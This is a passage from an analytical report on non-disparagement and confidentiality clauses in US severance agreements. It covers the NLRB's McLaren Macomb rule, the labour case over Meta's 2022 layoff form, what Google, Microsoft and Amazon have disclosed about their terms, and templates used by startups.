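Without a count, most claims about how common the terms are rest on the experience of people who draft or administer these agreements. The strongest claim comes from Amy Spurling, who had worked in human resources for more than two decades. She told Leonhardt in 2023 that non-disparagement was a "very, very standard clause" and added, "I've never seen a release agreement that didn't include it."

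How much this proves depends on how many agreements she had seen and how varied they were, which she did not say. If she had read 100 unrelated agreements, her experience would be strong evidence, because if even 3% of agreements lacked the clause, the chance of finding it in all 100 would be only about 5%. But agreements from one employer usually come from one template. If her 100 came from five templates, she would have made only five independent observations, and even if 45% of templates lacked the clause, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding it in all five. Her remark is good evidence that the clause is common, but much weaker evidence that it is almost universal.

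Other sources are more cautious. The law firm Howard & Howard wrote in 2023 that non-disparagement and confidentiality provisions appear in "most severance agreements". Crowell & Moring's *NLRB Holds that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements with Broad Confidentiality* refers to terms that "might otherwise be considered standard". Fortune (2023) also used the word "standard" and said that agreements "frequently" include them. All three were writing about the NLRB's ruling against McLaren Macomb. Law firms have some interest in telling employers that a new ruling affects them, but they would gain little by inventing a practice, since their own clients could see that it did not exist.

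WorldatWork's *Provide a Smooth Transition with Better Severance Packages in 2023*, from an association of pay specialists, lists a non-disparagement clause "or" a clause keeping the agreement confidential among possible severance terms. It says employers seldom add noncompetes, so the mix of terms in separation agreements seems to differ from the mix Balasubramanian and his co-authors found in hiring documents. A high rate of bundling at hiring is therefore not a safe basis for estimating what employers bundle when workers leave.

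These practitioners mostly work for employers or sell them services, but their accounts agree with each other and fit LHH's finding that more than nine in ten companies require a release. Well over half of the separation agreements at large technology companies therefore probably contain a non-disparagement clause. The share could be above 90%, but the evidence for that is a handful of people's recollections. The inference is weaker for startups, because practitioners are less likely to see an agreement that a founder copied from the internet, or a departure with no agreement.

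### Why the agreements are hard to count

Employers have to file chief executives' contracts, but nobody keeps a register of ordinary employees' separation agreements. Many former employees have promised not to disclose the terms, so researchers can't simply ask them for copies. Some may not even be free to admit that an agreement exists, since NDAs often require people to keep the NDA itself secret, according to Fortune.

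Surveys tend to make restrictive agreements look rarer than they are, because people who must keep their agreements confidential are less likely to respond. Suppose 80 of 100 former employees signed a clause requiring them to keep their agreement confidential. If half of the other 20 answer a survey but only one in ten of the 80 do, the researcher will hear from ten people without the clause and eight with it. She will report that 44% of agreements are confidential, when the true figure is 80%. Because employers often use confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses together, she will probably undercount non-disparagement clauses too.

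The response rates in that example are invented, but restrictions on speech seem to change what people are willing to report. Employer reviews on Glassdoor became more negative after three states narrowed NDAs, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

Forgetting probably also lowers survey estimates. People who signed a long document in the week they lost their job may not remember every paragraph, and a survey that counts "don't know" as "no" will undercount the terms.

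The agreements that become public are unrepresentative in a different way. They often surface through lawsuits, agency investigations or leaks. Bishara and his co-authors give an example from hiring documents. IBM's court dispute with a former executive revealed that the company required more than 1,700 employees to sign noncompetes, with over 300 on an identical form. People are more likely to fight over or leak an agreement with harsh terms than a mild one, so a collection of public agreements will probably make the typical wording look stricter than it is, even though surveys of former employees may make such agreements look rarer than they are.

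Practitioners have seen many more agreements than outsiders, but lawyers must keep their clients' information confidential, so they can say a clause is standard but often can't show the documents that would prove it. The Federation of American Scientists has urged federal agencies to collect data on NDAs. That data could help if it also covered separation agreements. An easier first step would be to expand LHH's survey, which has already asked hundreds of managers whether they require a release. LHH could also ask them whether the form they use forbids disparagement.

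## Meta's 2022 layoff agreement and the labour board's response

A labour-law case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, revealed exactly how many laid-off employees signed its separation agreement, the kind of figure surveys have not provided. The technology site TechRadar reported that Meta offered the agreement to 7,511 laid-off non-supervisory employees in the United States between 21 August 2022 and 20 February 2023. According to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, 7,236 of them (96%) signed. The other 275 did not receive the extra severance pay and presumably kept their right to sue Meta and to criticise it.

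### What the form required

Anyone who signed the agreement promised not to make "disparaging, critical, or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about Meta's products, its operations or the circumstances of their departure. The wording appears in the law firm LCW's summary of the case, *Sections Of Separation Agreement Were Overly Broad Despite Savings Clause* (2024).

This goes further than a plain ban on disparagement. The word "critical" clearly covers true statements as well as false ones. "Detrimental" could cover a remark that criticises nothing, such as a true statement that a product will be late.

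The clause requiring employees to keep the agreement confidential let them disclose its terms only to a spouse, immediate family, an accountant or tax adviser, an arbitrator or a court. It barred them from sharing the terms with colleagues laid off the same morning.

All the signed agreements contained both clauses, so at Meta in those six months, every laid-off employee below supervisor level who accepted severance pay also accepted a non-disparagement clause. This count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to answer a survey. But it reflects a single decision by Meta's lawyers about what the form would contain, so it is strong evidence about Meta and almost none about Google or a startup.

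The count leaves out managers, because federal labour law does not protect most supervisors. They may have received the same form, a stricter one, or terms they negotiated. At least one senior employee, former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams, accepted a non-disparagement clause when she left Meta in 2017. The count also excludes staff in other countries and anyone who resigned. The dates it covers probably reflect the law more than Meta's practice, because a charge under federal labour law can normally cover only the six months before it is filed. Meta may well have used the same form before and after those dates.

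### The 2020 rulings and McLaren Macomb

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that this right also applies in workplaces without a union. It is illegal for employers to interfere with this right, and the NLRB has changed its position more than once on whether merely offering someone a severance agreement can count as interference.

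In 2020 the board decided that offering a severance agreement usually did not break the law by itself. Baylor University Medical Center had offered departing staff an agreement that barred them from helping anyone else bring a claim against it. The board approved the offer without examining the wording closely, because nobody had to sign, the promises applied only after the job ended, and nobody alleged that the hospital had dismissed people unlawfully or put improper pressure on them. A few months later the board used the same reasoning to approve an agreement from IGT, a maker of gambling machines, that told former employees not to "disparage or discredit" the company.

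Those rulings were in force when Meta laid people off, and by their standard its offer was probably lawful because employees could refuse it and it paid them extra. The NLRB's docket page for the case, *Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists a single allegation, "Coercive Rules", and no unlawful dismissals.

The NLRB's *McLaren Macomb* (2023) overturned both rulings on 21 February 2023. The case concerned 11 workers at the Michigan hospital whose two clauses were quoted earlier. They mainly greeted patients and visitors at its surgery centre. Early in the pandemic, the hospital sent them home. It ended their jobs in June 2020 and offered each severance pay without telling their union. All 11 signed the severance agreement.

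The board relied on an older test, under which an employer's conduct counts as interference if it would reasonably tend to discourage employees from using their rights, regardless of the employer's motive or whether anyone actually felt intimidated. The board held that a contract's wording alone can do this if employees must give up those rights to get the severance money. An employer therefore breaks the law by making such an offer, and whether the employee accepts it is "immaterial".

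The board also had a practical reason for not waiting until someone signs. A person who has signed a promise of silence and means to keep it is unlikely to report it to the authorities. In a 2001 case, a former employee of Clark Distribution Systems refused to help a board investigator because he feared the company would stop his severance pay and sue him.

All 11 hospital workers signed, so their case did not show how the rule works when someone refuses. Bandini's *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions* describes a later case that did. Leena Mammen, a radiologist, resigned from Valley Radiology in July 2023 while she still owed the practice a significant part of a $50,000 signing bonus. The practice offered to let her keep the money if she signed a separation agreement with non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. She never replied, kept the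 money and filed a charge with the board. In March 2026 a judge found that the offer alone had broken the law. The practice did not dispute that the offer was unlawful under *McLaren Macomb*, but argued that the board should overrule that decision.

The hospital's non-disparagement clause failed because it was too broad. It would have stopped a former employee from telling the public that the hospital had broken labour law. It also covered criticism of the hospital's affiliates, officers and agents, and it applied "at all times hereafter". Employees' public criticism in a labour dispute normally loses legal protection only if it is disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue, but the clause was not limited to such criticism. Under the confidentiality clause, a former employee could not warn an old colleague who had just received the same offer, or reveal that the agreement contained an unlawful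 term.

The board allowed "narrowly tailored" restrictions but declined to define the phrase. It noted only that earlier decisions had approved releases in which employees gave up their own employment claims up to the date of the agreement. These decisions offer little help to a company that wants a lawful non-disparagement clause.

The majority described its decision as a return to the law before 2020. That is largely right for non-disparagement clauses, because the board had found a broad one unlawful at Shamrock Foods in 2018. But Bandini has the better argument on clauses that keep the agreement itself confidential. She points out that the board had never before held such a clause unlawful, and that it had to overrule part of the Shamrock decision to do so.

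Marvin Kaplan, the board's only Republican at the time, defended the 2020 rulings as "sound, pragmatic decisions", according to the trade publication HR Dive. He still agreed that the hospital had acted unlawfully, because it had dealt directly with the workers instead of their union. This allowed the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit to avoid the larger dispute in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024). As the law firm Fredrikson explains, the hospital's other violations were enough to make the offer unlawful, and the board's new rule remained binding precedent.

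### The judge's decision on Meta

The day after the *McLaren Macomb* decision, a former Meta employee who had signed the agreement filed a charge with the board. TechRadar names the complainant as David James Carlson. In such cases the board's General Counsel prosecutes, an administrative law judge hears the evidence, and the losing side can appeal to the board's members. Judge Andrew Gollin issued his decision on 19 July 2024.

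The General Counsel argued that Meta's clauses were substantially similar to the hospital's. Meta's went further in one respect, because they forbade harmful statements to "any person or entity", whereas the hospital's forbade them to its employees and the general public.

Meta based its defence on the agreement's savings clause, which left employees free to contact the NLRB on their own initiative, give it relevant information and take part in its investigations. The hospital's agreement in *McLaren Macomb* had allowed disclosure to an agency only under legal compulsion. Meta's clause therefore removed much of the *McLaren Macomb* board's worry about witnesses afraid to talk to investigators.

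Gollin found that the savings clause was not enough, partly because it protected only dealings with the board, and employees have many other rights under the same law. Suppose a former Meta engineer believed that the company had picked people for the layoff because they had complained together about working hours. The clause would protect her if she told an NLRB investigator, but not if she told a reporter or asked former colleagues to join her in a public letter, although federal labour law can protect those actions too.

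His other reason was that the clause appeared four and five pages away from the restrictions it was supposed to qualify, which he considered too far to make their limits clear. This reason seems weaker, because an engineer who read the whole contract would have seen all of these passages, though she would have had to work out how they fitted together.

Gollin also noted that neither restriction had a time limit. LCW reports that he based his conclusion on all these points together, so it is unclear whether Meta could have made the agreement lawful by moving the savings clause or ending the restrictions after a year. A broader savings clause would have most directly addressed his main objection.

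Meta had an understandable complaint about timing, since Gollin judged its 2022 offer by a rule the board adopted in 2023. Another judge, Eleanor Laws, had dealt with the same problem three weeks earlier in a case against Prime Communications. She reasoned that applying the new rule to old agreements was not unjust if the employer only had to withdraw the overbroad wording and could replace it with narrower wording. The agreements also had no end date, so they continued to restrict people after the law changed.

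The order against Meta was similarly mild. It required the company to stop using the two clauses and, according to Sherwood News, to notify all signers that it had revoked them. Reports of the order don't mention a fine or suggest that anyone would have to return the severance pay. They also don't suggest that Meta would lose the release of claims, which is probably the part of the agreement it valued most.

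News reports disagreed about how freely people had signed. DiFeliciantonio (2024), in *Meta nondisclosure layoff pacts violated law, judge rules*, wrote that Meta "forced" them to sign to receive severance, while KTNV wrote that they "voluntarily signed". Gollin did not have to choose between these descriptions, because the offer was unlawful under *McLaren Macomb* either way.

The order would protect some criticism by former employees that labour law usually does not, such as a post calling an app badly built. The non-disparagement clause covered both products and working conditions, and the order would stop Meta from enforcing any of it. A former engineer could then publish such a post without breaking her separation agreement, as long as she revealed no company secrets.

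The judge's order has not yet taken effect. A judge's order in these cases is a recommendation, which the board adopts automatically only if nobody appeals. Meta appealed in September 2024 and filed its last listed brief that October. The NLRB still showed the case as open in January 2026, with no decision from the board's members.

### Where the rule stands now

In April 2026 the NLRB applied *McLaren Macomb* to agreements much harsher than Meta's. The case, *Prime Communications, LP* (2026), concerned a phone retailer in Texas. In November 2019 a human-resources representative told Spencer Smith, a financial operations analyst there, to quit or be fired. The company later offered him $5,000 to sign a separation agreement, which he signed the same day. Its non-disparagement clause was "intended to be as broad as possible". It covered published information about the company "whether true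 or untrue" and prohibited Smith from calling or emailing any Prime employee. Under their own agreements, some of his former colleagues had to pay $5,000 for each breach.

The board upheld Judge Laws's ruling and ordered Prime to withdraw the clauses and write to everyone who had signed them. But in a footnote, two of the three members who decided the case, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, said they would be open to reconsidering *McLaren Macomb* and were applying it only because there was no three-member majority to overrule it. Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* describes the three-vote requirement as a tradition. Prime had also offered no arguments for its objections to the judge's reading of the clauses, so the board did not need to defend that reading. The case confirms that the rule was in force in April, but it is poor evidence that the board's current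 members support it.

The General Counsel's office has already reversed its position on *McLaren Macomb*. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reports that in February 2025 the acting General Counsel withdrew his predecessor's memo on the decision, though such memos do not bind the board or its judges. In May 2026 Bandini, a lawyer in the office, asked the board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in the Valley Radiology case. On 26 August the General Counsel, Crystal Carey, repeated the request in a memo reported by the law firm Benesch.

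By then the Senate had given the board the third Republican vote it lacked, confirming a new member on 7 August, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The new majority overturned its first precedent on 23 September, but that precedent concerned discipline for employees who lose their temper while exercising their rights, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the board had overruled *McLaren Macomb* or decided Meta's appeal. An employer that offers Meta's wording to an ordinary engineer today is therefore still breaking federal labour law as the board interprets it, though that may soon change.

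Bandini proposes that a severance clause should be unlawful only if it explicitly waives a protected right and is not narrowly tailored. If the board rejects that test, she wants the board to return to the 2020 rulings. Meta's agreement would probably be lawful under either standard.

| Test | When an offer is unlawful | Result for Meta's form |
|---|---|---|
| *McLaren Macomb*, in force | The wording would restrict protected activity and is not narrowly tailored | Unlawful, according to Gollin |
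| General Counsel's proposal | The wording explicitly gives up a protected right and is not narrowly tailored | Probably lawful, because the clauses do not mention labour disputes and the savings clause preserves access to the NLRB |
| 2020 rulings | The employer also dismissed people unlawfully, discriminated against them for using their rights, or otherwise coerced them | Probably lawful, because the docket lists no such allegation |

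Bandini argues for a looser rule partly because of how employees read contracts. She says they do not study every document with labour law in mind, and would understand a general non-disparagement clause as protecting the company's public reputation. She adds that former employees usually have less at stake in conditions at their old workplace. Companies also have legitimate reasons to protect their reputations, and a strict rule could prevent severance deals that both sides want.

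These arguments fit Meta's form rather badly. A careful reader would assume that a promise not to make critical comments "to any person or entity" covers a complaint to a former colleague as well as public statements. In a layoff of thousands, people who have left also still have a good deal at stake. Many are deciding at the same time whether to accept the same contract, and someone who has already signed may be the best person to ask about it.

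The proposed test also has the awkward consequence that an employer could apparently make some unlawful bans on disparagement lawful by deleting the one sentence that protects the employee. Bandini would allow a bare ban, because it does not mention protected rights. Yet she concludes that Valley Radiology's ban is unlawful because it has an exception for truthful testimony in an "administrative proceeding" under a subpoena or court order. She reasons that the exception shows the ban applies to government agencies, and so forbids employees to volunteer information to them.

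Her brief also provides some evidence that the clauses are common. She calls non-disparagement clauses "commonplace" and describes them, along with confidentiality clauses and releases, as standard practice in many severance agreements. She had a reason to make the clauses sound ordinary, and she cites a drafting checklist and a legal treatise rather than a count of agreements. But the *McLaren Macomb* majority, which wanted the opposite result, also observed that IGT's clause was substantially identical to the hospital's. A hospital, a gambling-machine maker, a radiology practice and Meta all used similar language, probably because they drew on common legal drafting habits. All four examples come from disputes, so they may be stricter than the average agreement.

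The board usually applies a new standard to every case still pending, which is why Meta's 2022 form failed the test set in 2023 by *McLaren Macomb*. If the board overturns that decision before it rules on Meta's appeal, it would probably uphold the form for the same reason, and the 7,236 people who signed it would remain bound by both clauses as far as federal labour law is concerned.

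## What is documented at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's clauses became public because a former employee filed a charge with the NLRB, but no complete copy of a layoff agreement from Google, Microsoft or Amazon appears to be public, even though the three companies have laid off tens of thousands of people since 2022. Most public information about their terms comes from the companies' own statements in 2022, when shareholders were asking about secrecy over harassment and discrimination. The rest comes from two Microsoft executives' agreements, 2001 press reports about an Amazon clause, and a labour-law judge's 2025 decision on the papers that Amazon staff sign when they join.

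The text of a contract is the best evidence of what someone promised. A company's description of it is weaker evidence because the company chooses what to describe, and so are former employees' accounts because they may misremember the wording. An executive's contract, even if authentic, can be a poor guide to what an engineer signed.

### What the shareholders asked

For the 2022 annual meetings of Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, investors submitted nearly identical proposals asking each board to publish a report on the risks of using "concealment clauses". Shareholders of an American public company can, under certain conditions, put such a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The company prints the proposal in its proxy statement, which tells shareholders what they will vote on, and the board usually adds a reply.

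PRI's *Report on Concealment Clauses*, an entry in an investor network's database, defines a concealment clause as any employment or post-employment agreement that would limit someone's ability to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment and discrimination. It can be an arbitration, non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement. A promise not to criticise the company's software would count only if it also limited discussion of unlawful acts at work.

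The investors accepted other kinds of secrecy. They wrote, in text that Amazon (2022) printed in its proxy statement, that the company "wisely" used such clauses to protect trade secrets. They worried that a company could repeatedly settle harassment cases without its shareholders finding out. ICCR (2022), a coalition of investors, gave the example of Pinterest, which had for years required people who settled discrimination claims to stay silent. Pinterest then paid $22.5 million to settle a former executive's discrimination suit, and shareholders sued its executives.

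The investors also cited a McKinsey finding that companies with the best workplace cultures returned 60% more to shareholders than median companies. This is weak support, because profitable companies may find it easier to treat employees well. Either way, shareholders have reason to want to know about hidden lawsuits.

Both boards recommended a vote against the proposal. It had little chance at Alphabet, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled over 51% of the votes, according to another investor's proposal in Alphabet's *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2022). The boards' written replies are still useful because federal securities law prohibits misleading statements in a proxy statement, which gives directors good reason to describe their contracts accurately. However, they had no reason to describe terms that the investors had not asked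 about.

### Google

Only one sentence from Google's severance agreements seems to be public, which Alphabet's board quoted in its reply. Under it, nothing in the agreement prevents the signer from "disclosing the facts or circumstances underlying your claim or action" for sexual assault, harassment, discrimination or related retaliation. The board said the sentence appears in both severance and settlement agreements, and it did not distinguish between executives and ordinary staff.

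This savings clause lets a former employee speak to anyone, including a journalist, but only about a short list of subjects. It also refers to "your" claim, so it might not protect an engineer's account of watching a manager harass a colleague, since she may have no claim of her own. The board left this limit out of its summary and said that Google's agreements do not prohibit disclosing the facts behind claims of harassment or discrimination, but in a dispute a court would start from the contract's wording.

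The board neither confirmed nor denied that the agreement bans disparagement. A sentence beginning "nothing in this Agreement prevents you" is plausibly there to limit another clause, but that clause could be about confidentiality alone, and lawyers also add such sentences as a precaution. It is therefore undocumented whether Google forbids laid-off engineers to criticise it or requires them to keep their severance terms secret.

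Google's California agreements may allow more than the quotation suggests. California prescribes a sentence preserving the right to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace generally, so if Google's form restricts what Californians can say about their workplace, it should include that broader wording too.

The board also quoted Google's employment agreement, which preserves any right to discuss "terms, wages, and working conditions of employment, as protected by applicable law". This adds little, since employees would have those legal rights anyway. Google made a more substantial change in 2019, when it announced that it would stop requiring employees to arbitrate employment disputes. An employee who refuses severance and keeps her claims can therefore bring them in open court.

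In 2020, Alphabet settled lawsuits by shareholders over what they called a toxic work environment. According to the 2022 shareholder proposal, Alphabet agreed in the $300 million settlement to limit confidentiality restrictions in harassment and discrimination cases. The board's reply, which does not mention the lawsuits, instead cites a September 2020 statement in which the company committed to "continuing to allow" employees who settle claims of sexual harassment and related retaliation to disclose the facts.

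According to the board, the company was continuing an existing practice, and the commitment applied to people who settle claims. The sentence in the severance agreements goes further because it also covers discrimination and applies to people who leave with severance pay. Neither the commitment nor that sentence would help an engineer who lost her job in 2023 and wants to say that Google mismanaged a product.

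There is even less evidence for DeepMind, Alphabet's London-based AI lab, which was a separate Alphabet company when the board wrote its reply and became part of Google DeepMind only in 2023. The board said every Alphabet company would check its policies each year against the group's guiding principles, but the sentence it quoted came from Google's agreements. That sentence does not show what DeepMind's departing researchers signed then or sign now.

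It is not even confirmed that Google required employees to sign an agreement to receive severance. Hale's *Google apparently holds out on paying maternity, medical bills to laid-off employees* quotes a spokesperson who described the 2023 severance payment as separate from pay for the notice period. A company that wanted a signature in exchange for severance would probably separate the two payments, but it might also do so for other reasons.

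### Microsoft

In *Microsoft announces four new employee workforce initiatives* (June 2022), Pannoni and Coleman wrote on behalf of the company's legal and personnel departments that its US settlement and separation agreements no longer stopped workers from disclosing conduct they perceived as illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or a wage and hour violation.

They also acknowledged that Microsoft's settlement and separation agreements "had typically included confidentiality provisions". This is the best evidence that such terms were usual at Microsoft before 2022, though it is unclear whether they covered the severance amount, the events that led to the departure, or both.

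The promise is broader than Google's sentence in some ways. It covers unpaid overtime, and it extends beyond the signer's own claim, so an engineer could describe what happened to a colleague. She need only perceive the conduct as illegal, which presumably protects her if she is wrong about the law.

But Pannoni and Coleman wrote only about "confidentiality language" and did not mention disparagement. The promise would not help someone who wanted to say that Microsoft had ignored a security flaw, unless the flaw involved one of the five listed kinds of conduct. Pannoni and Coleman also did not say whether Microsoft's agreements prohibit such criticism.

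Microsoft's announcement did not say whether the company would still enforce the restrictive language in separation agreements that people had already signed. It said only that these agreements "no longer include" that language. The same announcement was more specific about noncompete clauses, which Microsoft said it would remove from US employee agreements and would not enforce in existing ones, except against its most senior leaders.

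Some press coverage made the change sound much larger. Hinchliffe (2022) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Microsoft would no longer include non-disclosure clauses in separation agreements, and called this a victory for the campaign behind California's Silenced No More Act. A reader could easily have concluded that former Microsoft employees were now free to talk about anything.

ITPro's *Microsoft overhauls staff contracts, abandons 'non-compete clauses' to comply with state laws* gave a less flattering explanation. House Bill 1795, a new law on such agreements, took effect in Microsoft's home state of Washington the day after the announcement, and Microsoft had not mentioned the law. If the law was the reason, Microsoft was mostly telling its Washington staff that it would comply. But it applied the change across the United States, so employees in states without a similar law benefited.

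There appears to be no public copy of Microsoft's layoff agreement to check this against. The company's 2026 voluntary retirement programme, which Fortune reported was open to more than 8,500 US employees, used a "Separation Agreement and Release". That title confirms that people gave up legal claims, but not that they agreed to limits on what they could say.

#### Two executives' agreements

Thanks to SEC disclosure rules, outsiders know more about how Microsoft's leaders left than about how its engineers did.

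Richard Belluzzo resigned as Microsoft's president and chief operating officer in 2002. The *Richard Belluzzo Resignation Agreement* (2002), available in full on the legal site FindLaw, has no non-disparagement clause and no promise to keep the terms secret. Microsoft gave him a $350,000 bonus and let him keep a $15 million advance. If either side sued to enforce the agreement, the loser would pay the winner's legal fees.

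The agreement alone does not show whether Belluzzo remained free to criticise Microsoft, because it also required him to sign a separate release "in a form acceptable to Microsoft", which FindLaw does not reproduce. According to the agreement, the two documents together contained all the parties' promises, so any ban on disparagement would have been in the release.

Steven Sinofsky, who ran Microsoft's Windows division, left in November 2012 and reached an agreement with the company the following July. GeekWire (2013) reprinted Microsoft's summary of the agreement from an SEC filing. Sinofsky agreed not to disparage the company, work for certain competitors or recruit Microsoft's staff. He also agreed to help with litigation and release his claims. In return he received 418,361 shares, worth more than $14 million, in instalments until August 2016.

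Most or all of these shares had not yet vested when he left, so he would probably have lost them without the agreement. Paying in instalments also gave Microsoft leverage, because the payments were for "the performance of his obligations" and it could presumably have stopped them if he broke those obligations. The summary does not mention any promise by Microsoft not to disparage Sinofsky.

GeekWire reported that Sinofsky's clause expired at the end of 2013, about six months after the agreement. That was unusually short, since Meta's 2022 form and most of the chief executives' clauses in Kalfen's sample had no time limit. The agreement is good evidence that Microsoft has been willing to accept a short ban, at least for an executive with $14 million at stake and presumably a lawyer. An engineer offered 12 weeks' pay would have had much less room to negotiate.

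### Amazon

Of the three companies, only Amazon has publicly confirmed using non-disparagement clauses when ordinary employees leave. In a report updated in May 2022, Amazon (2022) wrote that it used confidentiality clauses, "including non-disclosure or non-disparagement clauses", in separation agreements and in settlements of employees' claims, and that these clauses could restrict people from publicly discussing alleged unlawful acts. Amazon did not quote the clauses or say how many people had signed them.

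The company called these "limited circumstances", which describes the kinds of document involved but not necessarily the number of people. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, and Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) reported another 16,000 the following January. In both rounds, Amazon offered severance pay to people who did not find another job at the company. If the layoff form contains the clause, thousands of people may have accepted it within a few months.

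It is unclear whether it does, because the agreements from Amazon's layoffs between 2022 and 2026 do not appear to be public. The 2022 report describes separation agreements as "often (but not always) individually negotiated", which fits a dispute with one employee better than a layoff of 16,000. Amazon may use different wording for individual disputes and mass layoffs.

The report describes an exception that lets former employees take concerns about allegedly unlawful conduct to law enforcement or government regulators. Unlike Google's sentence and Microsoft's promise, this exception covers every kind of unlawful conduct, but it does not let people speak publicly. An engineer who signed could report unpaid overtime to the Department of Labor but might breach the agreement by describing it on a podcast.

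Amazon defended the restriction by saying that these agreements usually settle all the claims an employee has made or could make, and that it is therefore common practice to ask the person not to repeat allegations publicly or make new ones. This is fairly persuasive when someone has accused the company of something and accepted money to end the dispute, but much less so for a laid-off engineer who has never accused anyone and wants her severance pay.

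It also leaves former employees with less freedom than current ones. Amazon's communications policy encourages employees to discuss their personal work experiences on Glassdoor, Twitter and Instagram, and doesn't require approval. An employee could post a critical review under this policy, but if she lost her job, she would have to give up posting another to collect severance.

Amazon told shareholders in its reply that this report already gave the investors what they wanted, and that it had asked them to withdraw the proposal, which they declined to do. Amazon had told its investors more than Alphabet told its own about how its agreements restrict speech. But Amazon itself had assessed the risks of its clauses and found its existing policies sufficient, so the investors had some reason to want more.

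The 2022 description may now be out of date for employees in Washington state, where Amazon has its headquarters. The Washington law that ITPro linked to Microsoft's announcement took effect about a month after Amazon updated its report. Amazon said its clauses complied with local laws, so its exception for Washington staff may have widened since then.

#### The 2001 clause

The most recent wording available dates from January 2001, when Amazon announced that it would lay off about 1,300 people, 15% of its workforce. Nerney (2001), in *Silence of the AMZNs*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the separation agreement barred ordinary employees from making disparaging remarks about the company to the media or to "any individual". That is nearly as broad as Meta's 2022 ban on critical comments to "any person or entity".

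The Journal described such clauses as standard for executives, and Nerney could not see what damaging secrets rank-and-file employees might reveal. In 2023, practitioners called the clause standard for layoffs in general. It may have spread from executives to other staff in the two decades between these accounts, but the impressions of a few journalists and managers are weak evidence of a trend.

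Jeremy Puma, a laid-off customer-service employee, told eWeek that people would get two weeks' pay if they refused to sign and 12 weeks' pay if they agreed. Internet News' *Amazon to Cut Product Offerings, Drop Layoff Clause* put the difference at six weeks' pay plus $500, so the exact amount employees would gain by signing is uncertain. Some of Puma's colleagues, who were already trying to form a union, took the clause to the press and urged employees to email executives about it.

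Amazon backed down within days. Its spokesman, Bill Curry, told Internet News that the company had listened to its employees and decided to "get rid of" the clause because of the additional pain it was causing. The Seattle Post-Intelligencer, however, reported that hourly workers could delete the clause but managers and salaried staff could not. If so, the clause would still have bound most software engineers who signed it.

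None of these reports mentions Amazon reducing the payment once it removed the clause. Amazon seems to have been willing to pay hourly workers the same amount for the release of claims alone, which suggests that their silence was worth very little to the company, or at least less than avoiding the bad publicity. This is slight evidence against the idea that severance pay includes a meaningful sum for non-disparagement. It is also a rare case of laid-off staff getting a standard form changed, which they did by complaining publicly before they signed.

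#### What Amazon staff promise when they join

Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that the agreements employees sign when they join leave them free to discuss alleged unlawful conduct publicly. A labour-law judge has since considered a version that salaried staff signed from 2020 until early 2024 (Sorg-Graves, 2025, *Amazon.com Services LLC*). Those staff promised to keep Amazon's confidential information secret during their employment and "at all times thereafter". The very broad definition of confidential information included products, research projects, legal affairs and future plans, unless the information was generally known to the public.

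The agreement exempted only the terms of the employee's "own employment". Sorg-Graves found this unlawful because a reasonable employee would conclude that she could not discuss her colleagues' pay or conditions. Amazon added co-workers to the exception in early 2024, but it did not prove that it had told existing staff of the change. The company lawyer who oversees the agreements testified that he would need a labour lawyer's advice to decide whether particular actions broke them.

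The decision does not cover severance agreements, but the judge noted that Amazon's hiring agreements do not address negative comments. An engineer who refuses a severance agreement would therefore still be free under her hiring agreements to criticise Amazon using information that is already public.

### The three compared

The table covers agreements for ordinary employees, except where it mentions an executive.

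| Term | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on criticism | Undocumented | Undocumented, though an executive accepted one in 2013 | Company confirms using non-disparagement clauses; current wording not public |
| Secrecy of the agreement's terms | Undocumented | Confidentiality provisions were typical before June 2022; contents not public | Company confirms using confidentiality clauses, but not whether they cover the terms |
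| Exceptions | Facts behind the signer's own claim of harassment, discrimination or related retaliation | Perceived illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or wage violations | Reports of any allegedly unlawful conduct to the authorities |
| Time limit | Undocumented | Undocumented; about six months for the executive | Undocumented |
| Mutual promise | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
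| Remedy for a breach | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Best evidence | One sentence of contract text, 2022 | Company announcement, 2022 | Company report, 2022 |

The exceptions are the only terms for which all three companies have given details. If a laid-off engineer who had signed a non-disparagement agreement criticised the company in a public post, the subject of the post would determine whether the company's stated exception protected her.

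| Subject of the post | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager sexually harassed her | Yes | Yes | No, but she may tell the authorities |
| Her manager sexually harassed a colleague | Doubtful | Yes | No, but she may tell the authorities |
| The company illegally withheld her overtime pay | No | Yes | No, but she may tell the authorities |
| The company illegally misled customers about security | No | No | No, but she may tell the authorities |
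| The company released software that was lawful but badly built | No | No | No |

State or federal law might protect some of the posts that these exceptions leave out. For example, California's rule would cover a post saying the company illegally withheld overtime pay, if she reasonably believed it had. State laws against concealing unlawful conduct would not normally protect the post in the last row, which is about lawful but careless engineering. The shareholders who asked about concealment clauses in 2022 did not ask the companies to allow such criticism either.

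## Startups and other technology firms, and the leverage of private shares

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have legal departments to write their separation agreements. A company with 30 employees is more likely to start with a template from a law firm or legal publisher, fill in the names and the amount, and perhaps ask a lawyer to check the result. Whoever wrote the template therefore largely decides what the departing employee will promise.

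### Model agreements

The law firm Orrick (2023) offers startups more than 50 customisable forms and document generators, and compares the service to open-source software. Priori Legal, an online marketplace for lawyers, provides a complete template for departures, the *Separation Agreement and General Release*. Square brackets mark the parts a company must fill in or may leave out, such as the whole paragraph on age-discrimination claims. The only brackets in the non-disparagement clause are around "he/she", so a founder who fills in the blanks and changes nothing else will include the clause.

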